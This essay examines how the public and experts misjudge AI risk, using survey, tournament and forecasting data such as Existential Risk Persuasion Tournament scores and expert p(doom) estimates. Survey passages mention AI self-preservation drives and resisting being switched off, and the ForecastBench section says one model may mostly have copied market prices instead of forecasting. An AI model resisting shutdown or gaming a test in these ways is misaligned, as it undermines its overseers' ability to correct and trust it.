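Experiments support part of this account. A message about a risk becomes more negative as people pass it along a chain, especially if they dread the topic. Showing them the original message again does little to reverse this. Something similar may happen when people discuss AI online. In the posts that *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) examines, some users urge others to "see what others are saying", and some list one consequence after another, from the death of traditional websites to disputes over historical facts. The researchers conclude that repeating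 cases and linking them makes the danger seem greater than isolated incidents would. But we can't tell from the posts alone how much readers' estimates of the risk change.

A commentary from the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation, argues that it has never been clear what "amplification" means. It might mean that the media give a risk more coverage than it deserves, or that the risk itself grows. The first meaning requires a measure of how much coverage the risk deserves. Without one, calling public concern "amplified" assumes that the technical experts are right. If the experts have underestimated a risk, the people who draw attention to it are correcting an error.

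### Experts as the source of public concern

In the taxi example, concern begins with an accident. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, argue that concern about AI began with public statements by experts. They applied the amplification framework to Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when people started to associate AI with risk, and which risks they meant. They found that people mostly meant existential risk, which became a popular topic after the last quarter of 2014. No AI disaster had occurred to explain the change, but experts had taken public positions on the subject. In December 2014, for example, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that AI could end mankind.

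The argument fits the amplification framework well, because scientists are among the stations that pass on signals, though here they also supplied the first one. That signal had secondary effects, including new research institutes. But the timing alone cannot show that experts caused the concern of the wider public, most of whom did not use Twitter. The data also end four years before ChatGPT made AI part of everyday life, so incidents may matter more now than they did then. "Expert" is a broad term here, since it includes Hawking, a physicist who did not build or study AI systems.

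If Neri and Cozman are right, the public partly copies its estimates from some experts, which is one way both groups could make the same mistake.

### What warnings about extinction do to people's judgements

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They all then rated what AI might do.

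The items about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI slightly more capable of causing such harms. In the second, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support. But this result narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they were testing, and the effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment.

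This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms. It is weaker evidence about distraction in politics, because participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them. Newspapers and legislatures can take up only a few issues at a time, so warnings about extinction could displace other AI harms there even if each person remained just as concerned about those harms.

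People's estimates of extinction risk can also change after a single event. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same questions before and after the talk. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely without outside interference.

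The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Prior knowledge made a clear difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

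We can't infer what the public thinks from this event, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. There was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who is one of the paper's two authors. Kestin, who moderated the discussion, did raise counterarguments.

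Kestin and Soares interpret the changes as people updating their beliefs, partly because those who changed their estimates tended to become more confident. But people can become more confident without becoming more accurate. A newcomer who hears a strong argument for the first time has good reason to change their mind, but may also give too much weight to the only argument they can remember. To separate these explanations, researchers could send similar audiences to an equally skilful talk by a sceptic and test everyone again months later.

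### Why "the public overestimates" is too simple

These mechanisms tend to make people exaggerate harms that are vivid, new or frightening, and overlook those that are dull or hard to notice. A harm can have features of both kinds. A pandemic started with the help of AI is frightening and easy to picture, which should raise perceived risk. But there are no past cases to recall, and people may respond too weakly to the number of deaths. Nobody can tell from the psychology alone whether the public's misperception factor for such a pandemic is above or below 1.

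People do not always judge vivid harms to be the most likely. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones, even after reading about extinction. Li and colleagues found that people considered physical injuries from generative AI less likely than other harms, and physical harms are the rarest kind in public incident reports. One participant said they would not ask AI for a nut-free recipe because a mistake could kill someone. That person may have rated injury as unlikely partly because they expected people to be careful.

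The public also includes people who make opposite errors. A keen user may miss harms that a chatbot's answers don't reveal, while a non-user may know about those harms but have a poor idea of how well the technology works.

### Judgements about fairness, consent and control

Some apparent errors may not be errors. Shrader-Frechette's point that laypeople often mean more by "risk" than the chance of harm applies to much of this research. Dread, for instance, depends partly on whether people chose a risk and can control it. Suppose two companies screen job applicants with the same AI system, and it wrongly rejects 5% of applicants at each. One company asks applicants for their consent and the other uses the system secretly. An applicant who calls the second company's practice riskier may know that the error rates are equal and be objecting to how the company treats her.

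Evidence from other technologies supports this reply. Brauner and colleagues' comparison of experts and the public describes a 2007 study of nanotechnology with 375 laypeople and 46 experts. The two groups differed in their values as well as their knowledge, so teaching laypeople more facts might not have closed the gap. People's perception of the risk of self-driving cars depends strongly on whether they trust the institutions that regulate the cars. In a British survey about AI, respondents felt powerless over the technology and thought governments and companies controlled its development. Someone who feels powerless may rate AI as very risky without having any particular accident in mind.

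But the reply works only when researchers ask how concerned people are or how risky something feels. It doesn't work when they ask how many people die from floods and from asthma, because someone who ranks floods first is wrong whatever they think about consent. Values can also distort estimates of probability through the affect heuristic. The applicant who resents secret screening may come to believe that the second company's system makes more mistakes, which is a factual error added to her moral objection.

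Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking people separately about probability, severity, fairness and control. If the public's probability estimates matched the best evidence but people still rated AI as riskier, their objection would be about values. If their estimates were also too high or too low, they would have misjudged the risk, even if their moral objections were sound.

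## How experts come to misjudge AI risk

Experts know more about AI than most people do, but their work can distort their judgement. An engineer may feel in control of a system she built, and her salary may depend on its success. A researcher at a charity that studies AI disasters may lose funding if disasters start to seem unlikely. Some of these influences lower experts' estimates of risk and others raise them, so it isn't obvious which way experts as a whole will err.

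### Familiarity and a sense of control

Familiarity can make experts too relaxed about AI, just as it can with chatbot users. Engineers may also trust themselves to fix whatever goes wrong. Both tendencies should lower their estimates of risk.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give this idea some support in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They analysed answers from 4,260 AI researchers, in what they believe is the largest survey of its kind. Only 9% of the researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in an earlier survey. When the researchers named their biggest worry about AI, nearly a quarter of their answers concerned how people might use or misuse it, while fewer concerned the technology itself or its developers. This pattern would make sense if researchers feel in control of their own work but not of what others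 do with it. Yet two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects.

Expertise does not always make people see less danger. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of AI scientists but only 21% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, discuss a 1985 study in which 15 experts rated 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. The experts rated 26 of the 30 as riskier than any of three groups of laypeople did.

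O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it than people at a distance, but their survey doesn't establish this. It found a wide variety of worries, and people can worry about different things while each feels sure of their own view.

### Employers and careers

Toxicologists provide the clearest evidence that experts' judgements vary with their employer. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) studied how experts and the public judge the dangers of chemicals. A shorter version (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic) reports that, among 170 American toxicologists, those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

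The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than other toxicologists that animal tests can predict effects on people. But when a test found evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others that the result applied to humans. The public, by contrast, trusted animal tests much more when they found cancer. The industry toxicologists were more doubtful about the results most likely to cost their employers money, though a toxicologist can have good scientific reasons to doubt a particular result.

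Later surveys found similar differences in other countries. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* reports that British toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than those in universities did. *Intuitive Toxicology II* reports that the technical judgements of toxicologists in Canada varied with their employer, gender and worldview. These surveys can't show whether working in industry changed people's views or whether people who already viewed chemicals favourably chose to work there.

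AI experts show the same pattern on some questions. In the Pew Research Center survey, experts at companies were much more confident than experts at universities that companies would use AI responsibly. They were not more confident in the government's ability to regulate AI, so they were not simply more trusting. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

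But commercial interest does not explain everything. Researchers in firms named job losses as their main worry slightly more often than other researchers (9% against 7%). In industry, 43% thought AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their text or images, even though this rule could be very expensive for the researchers' own employers. The share in universities was almost the same (47%). Karanam, who sorted most of the survey's written answers, adds that about 3% of researchers in both industry and academia were most worried about existential risk.

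The heads of AI companies are another case in which a financial interest in one answer may not lead a person to give it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have estimated "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at roughly 10–25%. They continued to build AI anyway. Their companies' interests would seem to favour lower estimates, although talk of danger can also make a product seem powerful.

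People paid to study AI risk have the opposite incentive, because a larger risk makes their work seem more important. They give higher estimates, but this is weak evidence that money affects them, since people who already fear AI have the most reason to take such jobs. Saeri and colleagues, who ran the Delphi study, acknowledge that some panellists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. Anonymous answers make it harder for one person to gain by exaggerating, but they would not remove a bias that most of the panel shared.

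### Specialisation and like-minded colleagues

An expert on one part of AI may know little about the rest. Someone who works on image recognition may never have studied how AI could help a terrorist, or how a future system might resist its operators. Specialists may overlook risks outside their field, and may exaggerate those inside it because they think about them so often.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how well 111 AI experts knew the main ideas of AI safety research. These included scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

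Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

There are three reasons to doubt this explanation. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²). The concern may also have come first, if worried people read more about AI safety. And people who know a set of arguments can be more likely to believe them even when the arguments are false, as is probably the case for people who know the vocabulary of astrology.

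Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data could not establish that the passages had an effect. This result offers little support for Field's explanation, but doesn't refute it, because a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years of study.

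The table shows how strongly different experts agreed with three statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

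The groups nearly agreed that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, so most experts seem to have come across the idea even if they didn't know its technical name. They disagreed much more about whether people could still turn the AI off. But there were no more than about ten safety researchers, and most came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, so they had probably read many of the same papers and discussed them with each other. They also knew somewhat less than the other experts about some technical parts of machine learning, so they could have blind spots too.

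Contact with like-minded colleagues pushes estimates towards whatever the group already believes. In life insurance, for example, underwriters estimate an applicant's chance of dying, and Wright and colleagues report that insurers assess trainees by how closely their judgements match those of senior staff. A trainee who copies the senior staff's mistakes will therefore pass. AI researchers whose supervisors all dismiss extinction, or all expect it, could adopt that view in the same way.

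However, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

### Past records and overconfidence

Past harms are a less reliable guide to future ones when a technology changes quickly, as AI does. An insurer can estimate next year's house fires from last year's because houses change slowly. Experts who rely on the record of past AI harms will tend to underestimate dangers that grow as AI becomes more capable. They could also overestimate a danger if defences improve faster than attacks.

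How much weight experts give to the past depends partly on what they expect AI to become. About half of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, was inevitable. Of those who thought so, 5% named existential risk or control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of the rest. The rest were more likely to worry about hype (10% against 2%). The two groups' disagreement about risk may therefore come more from different forecasts of the technology than from bias.

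Mad cow disease shows how badly experts can predict when they have no relevant record to draw on. In the early 1990s, they had to predict how many people would become ill from eating infected beef. Wright and colleagues say that the experts predicted the later deaths poorly and that British politicians selectively used expert predictions to reassure a frightened public.

Overconfidence makes such errors worse, and it can make estimates too low or too high. An overconfident sceptic might say 0.1% when the evidence supports a 5% chance of a disaster, and an overconfident pessimist might say 99% when it supports 60%. Published estimates of p(doom) range from about 0%, from the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to 99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Neither estimate alone proves overconfidence, but when two well-informed people disagree this much about the same question, at least one of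 them is far too confident in his own reasoning.

Experts can also make mistakes when they combine probabilities. Wright and colleagues cite a review of breast X-ray research, which found that doctors misunderstood how the chance of having cancer relates to the chance of a positive test. Experts could make the same mistake with tests of AI. Suppose 1 in 100 AI models is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 9 dangerous ones and 99 safe ones, so a flagged model has about an 8% chance of being dangerous (9 ÷ 108). An expert who thought the chance was 90% would overestimate the risk about elevenfold.

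### How surveys of experts add errors

Even if each expert has judged the risk well, a survey can misrepresent experts as a group if few of them respond. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 researchers, of whom 7.6% started the questionnaire and 4.3% (4,260 people) were included in the final analysis. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%.

A low response rate can bias a survey of AI researchers if worried researchers reply more often than others. For example, if 100 out of 1,000 researchers are very worried about AI, and 20% of them reply but only 5% of the others do, the survey receives 20 worried answers and 45 others. Very worried researchers would then make up 31% of the replies, when their true share is 10%. The error could also go the other way, if researchers who are enthusiastic about AI reply more often.

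Field thinks experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his survey. Saeri and colleagues have the same concern about their volunteers, who also chose which risks they knew enough about to rate. That choice could also raise the ratings, because people who fear a risk have more reason to study it.

The mix of men and women among the experts surveyed also affects the results. In Pew's survey, 53% of male experts but only 30% of female experts were more excited than concerned about AI. The overall figure was as high as 47% because most of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, and the same answers from each group, it would have been about 42%. But gender explains little of the gap between experts and the public, since only 15% of men and 7% of women among the public were more excited than concerned.

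The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked, especially when the question is about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the AI Impacts survey, in which half of the researchers gave a probability of 5% or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

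O'Donovan and colleagues share his concern, and they asked the open question about researchers' main worry to avoid suggesting any risk. Only 3% of researchers named existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey because researchers were answering different questions. A researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about criminals using it, because she is certain they will.

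The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers, which Karanam says involved subjective judgement. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. The AI Impacts question had counted severe and permanent disempowerment together with extinction. If every answer in all five categories concerned the same broad danger, and none fell into more than one category, the share would be 12%. The true share is probably between 3% and 12%.

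Small changes in wording affect other expert estimates as well. According to Sarma and colleagues, rewording a question about the same kind of advanced AI can move experts' predictions of its arrival by 10 to 15 years. In a 2023 survey, the median prediction for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but it's hard to believe that adoption alone would take 69 years. If experts can't give consistent dates for the technology, their estimates of the disasters it might cause are probably no more consistent.

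### When expertise improves judgement

Experts plainly still know more than the public on many questions. In research by Neil and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of Americans in a national sample understood that exposure to a carcinogen does not make a person likely to get cancer. Toxicologists know that the danger depends on the dose. Similarly, an AI engineer knows far more than a layperson about how a model works and what it can do.

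People who know how something works may still misjudge how likely it is to cause harm. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies comparing experts with laypeople and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately. They also found that social and demographic differences between the groups confounded the more recent results. For example, men and people with more education tend to worry less about chemicals, so a panel of highly educated men might rate the risks of chemicals lower than the public does, even without any expertise.

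The belief that experts are more accurate rested largely on the 1985 study with 15 experts. The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused (a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for laypeople). But the researchers had asked about "risk", and laypeople may have considered things like whether people choose the danger. The experts are also unlikely to have specialised in everything they rated, from mountain climbing to spray cans. Most of the studies in Rowe and Wright's review never measured accuracy, so the review does not show that experts are no better than laypeople.

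In a later experiment, reported in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments of risk*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) asked life insurance underwriters and university students how likely people were to die from various conditions. The underwriters did slightly better on several measures. Both groups overestimated the chances of death, though they ranked the conditions quite well.

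These underwriters judged the risk of death for a living but weren't much better at it than students. The reason may be that experts need feedback to improve, as Wright and colleagues argue in their 2009 review. An underwriter may insure someone who dies 20 years later, too late for the underwriter to learn much from the mistake. American weather forecasters repeatedly predict rain and soon find out whether it fell, and their probabilities are very accurate. People must also pay attention to the feedback. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but one study found that they judged the frequency of certain hands no better than anyone else.

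So expertise is most likely to improve estimates of risk when feedback is frequent, fast and clear. AI risks differ greatly in this respect.

| AI risk | How often experts can check a prediction | How soon | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot makes up facts | Constantly | Minutes or days | Usually clear |
| Criminals use cloned voices for fraud | Often | Days or months | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
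| A hiring system is biased | Often, if employers share their data | Months or years | Hard to tell from a single rejection |
| AI causes mass unemployment | Rarely | Years | The economy may have changed for other reasons |
| AI causes human extinction | Never | Not before it happens | No past cases to learn from |

An engineer who tests chatbots every day can learn to predict how often they make up facts, but that work gives her little practice at estimating the chance that AI will cause mass unemployment or extinction, even if she knows more about AI than almost anyone.

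Experts can also spoil their own feedback by acting on their predictions. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who guesses which customers will tip badly and gives them worse service. When they leave small tips, he concludes that he was right. An AI company's actions could instead prevent the outcome it predicted. If it expects criminals to misuse a new feature and therefore does not release it, nobody will find out whether the prediction was correct.

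## How accurate forecasts about AI have been

In 2022, experts and superforecasters predicted how fast AI would improve over the next few years, and both groups gave low probabilities to the progress that followed. They underestimated what AI would be able to do, but far fewer forecasts can be used to check whether they also misjudged the harm it causes.

### How to score a probability

No single outcome can prove an 80% forecast wrong, because the forecast allows a 20% chance that the event won't happen. Researchers therefore score many forecasts and average the results. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 80%:

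- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

Good scores require both calibration and resolution, as *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) explains. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day has perfect calibration but no resolution.

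Brier scores barely distinguish between people who forecast rare disasters. If no disaster happens, a 1% forecast scores 0.0001 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.000001, both very close to the perfect score of 0.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced some of the extinction estimates described earlier, also included short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These questions covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

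The institute summarises the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. Three of the questions are about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

| AI outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
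| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One in ten events with a 10% chance should happen, so giving a low probability to something that happened is not always a mistake, but doing so four times is harder to excuse. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so the forecasters may have made one large mistake about the pace of AI instead of four separate ones.

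The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, rather than because they understood AI better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

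Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. These scores cover all subjects, so they don't show how well the public forecast AI in particular.

However, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these rules. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose sharply.

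The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation, because some of their errors offset each other. It may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. A government that wants to know how capable AI will be next year should therefore at least compare its experts' forecasts with a trend extrapolated from recent results.

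Some famous predictions have overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five public predictions that have come due and rates four as failed. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its list can't show how often experts overestimate AI, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone underestimates AI progress.

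### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about extinction?

The institute wanted to know whether the best short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run risks. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

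This doesn't show that worried and unworried participants are equally likely to be right. The accuracy scores combined questions about AI with questions about subjects such as hydrogen prices, and skill at predicting those may have little to do with skill at judging AI. A score from at most 38 questions also depends partly on luck, which makes any real link between worry and accuracy harder to detect.

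Superforecasters have not proved themselves over such long periods either. A 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But a forecast made in 2022 about 2100 covers a period more than 90 times as long as those 300 days.

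Combined forecasts can also be accurate overall but biased on important subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. So a platform's good overall record is not enough reason to trust its forecasts about AI disasters.

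### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The tournament took place before ChatGPT existed, so its participants had less evidence about AI than people do now. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that the institute began in June 2025. The panel has about 1,400 members of the American public, 60 superforecasters, and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. The institute weights the public sample to match the population, but most people in the sample had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, so they may know more about AI than the average American.

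Most of the panel's questions concern 2030 or later, but two forecasts about 2026 can already be checked against results, and one was far too low. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, so the final figure for 2026 will be at least that high.

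The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the test set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that earlier systems had together solved three, although none had solved more than one on its own.

The panel did better when it forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos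 model. This passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

Panellists have responded to the evidence by expecting more from AI. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, their average rating of how much AI would affect society by 2040 rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. On the scale they used, 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. The superforecasters, whose ratings rose most, had made the least accurate forecasts about AI in the 2022 tournament.

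People may dispute the answer to a question about AI capabilities even when the time comes to settle it. The panel has forecast when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting skill. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI systems had matched the superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and published *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, disagreed. According to *The Copier Line*, the company objected that the human scores came from a single round in July 2024, while AI had kept improving. One model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices that the testers had shown it, so it may mostly have copied them. A more recent contest did not rely on old human scores. Hindustan Times reports that in September an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, competing against hundreds of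 entrants.

The institute initially misreported the panel's best-known early result. It said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, meaning that AI would, for example, complete years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of progress. Readers noticed the difference, and the institute corrected its report in November 2025.

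A predicted share of votes can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and that 20% would choose it even if it didn't. Her best prediction is that 26% will choose "rapid" (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20%), although she considers rapid progress unlikely. The institute had a good reason to ask about votes, since it can count them in 2030 even if people still disagree about what counts as rapid. But some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, so it is unclear what the 23% measures.

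### When experts and the public forecast the same harm

Researchers have rarely asked experts and the public to forecast the same harm and then compared the forecasts with the outcome. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) did this for COVID-19 in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* In April 2020, they asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists, statisticians and doctors, and 2,086 members of the British public to predict how bad the pandemic would be by the end of that year. In the table, the figures in brackets are each group's median estimate divided by the outcome, so a figure below 1 means the estimate was too low.

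| By 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 (0.40) | 20,000 (0.27) |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million (0.63) | 250,000 (0.04) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (0.81) | 40 (3.4) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (2.2) | 50 (11) |

The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are estimates, but the public's errors are too large for this to matter much. The public would have seemed about four times as alarmed as the experts in a poll that asked only how deadly the virus was to those who caught it in the UK, but less alarmed than the experts in one that asked how many people in the UK would die. The public was further from the truth on both questions. Surveys of AI risk could mislead in the same way, because someone may overestimate how bad an AI failure would be while underestimating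 how many people such failures will affect.

Recchia and colleagues also asked people for ranges that they thought each had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. If people had judged their own uncertainty well, about three of each person's four ranges would have contained the right answer. On average, 1.8 of an expert's ranges did, compared with 0.5 for the public. Members of the public who were good with numbers did only slightly better, at 0.7, so the public's errors were not mainly due to poor numeracy.

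Another British survey, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found a similar pattern in March 2020. Both healthcare workers and other people underestimated the pandemic, but healthcare workers came closer.

Experts sometimes overestimate epidemics. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, published forecasts tended to be too high, and only 37% of them fell between half and one and a half times the actual number of deaths. Good forecasts of how a disease spreads also don't guarantee good forecasts of the harm. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies in which people predicted COVID-19 cases better than mathematical models did, but their combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models' combined forecasts.

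Experts were more accurate than the public in the COVID-19 survey, but they may be less accurate about AI. Recchia and colleagues suggest that experts may have done well on fatality rates because they knew of early estimates. There are no comparable estimates of how often an AI system with a given ability causes a disaster. On the other hand, the experts were volunteers from social media who answered quickly, and government advisers with more time might have done better.

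### Why underestimating capability is not the same as underestimating harm

The tournament and the panel support only the claim that experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would perform on certain tests. None of the AI results described here measured harm, so they are not evidence that these forecasters also underestimated the harm AI would do or the chance that it would cause human extinction.

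A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate the harm it will cause. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of being able to attack a power grid by 2026. If it can, he sees a 20% chance of an attack that costs $100 billion. His expected harm is 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 billion = $2 billion. AI then gains the ability, which he had thought unlikely. But if better evidence shows that defences are strong and that the chance of such an attack is only 1%, the expected harm is $1 billion, half his estimate.

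If he had learned nothing new about defences, he should have raised his estimate to $20 billion when the ability arrived. Faster progress than expected is therefore a good reason to reconsider estimates of harm, and often to raise them. But AI can also improve defences, so the same progress could reduce some harms.

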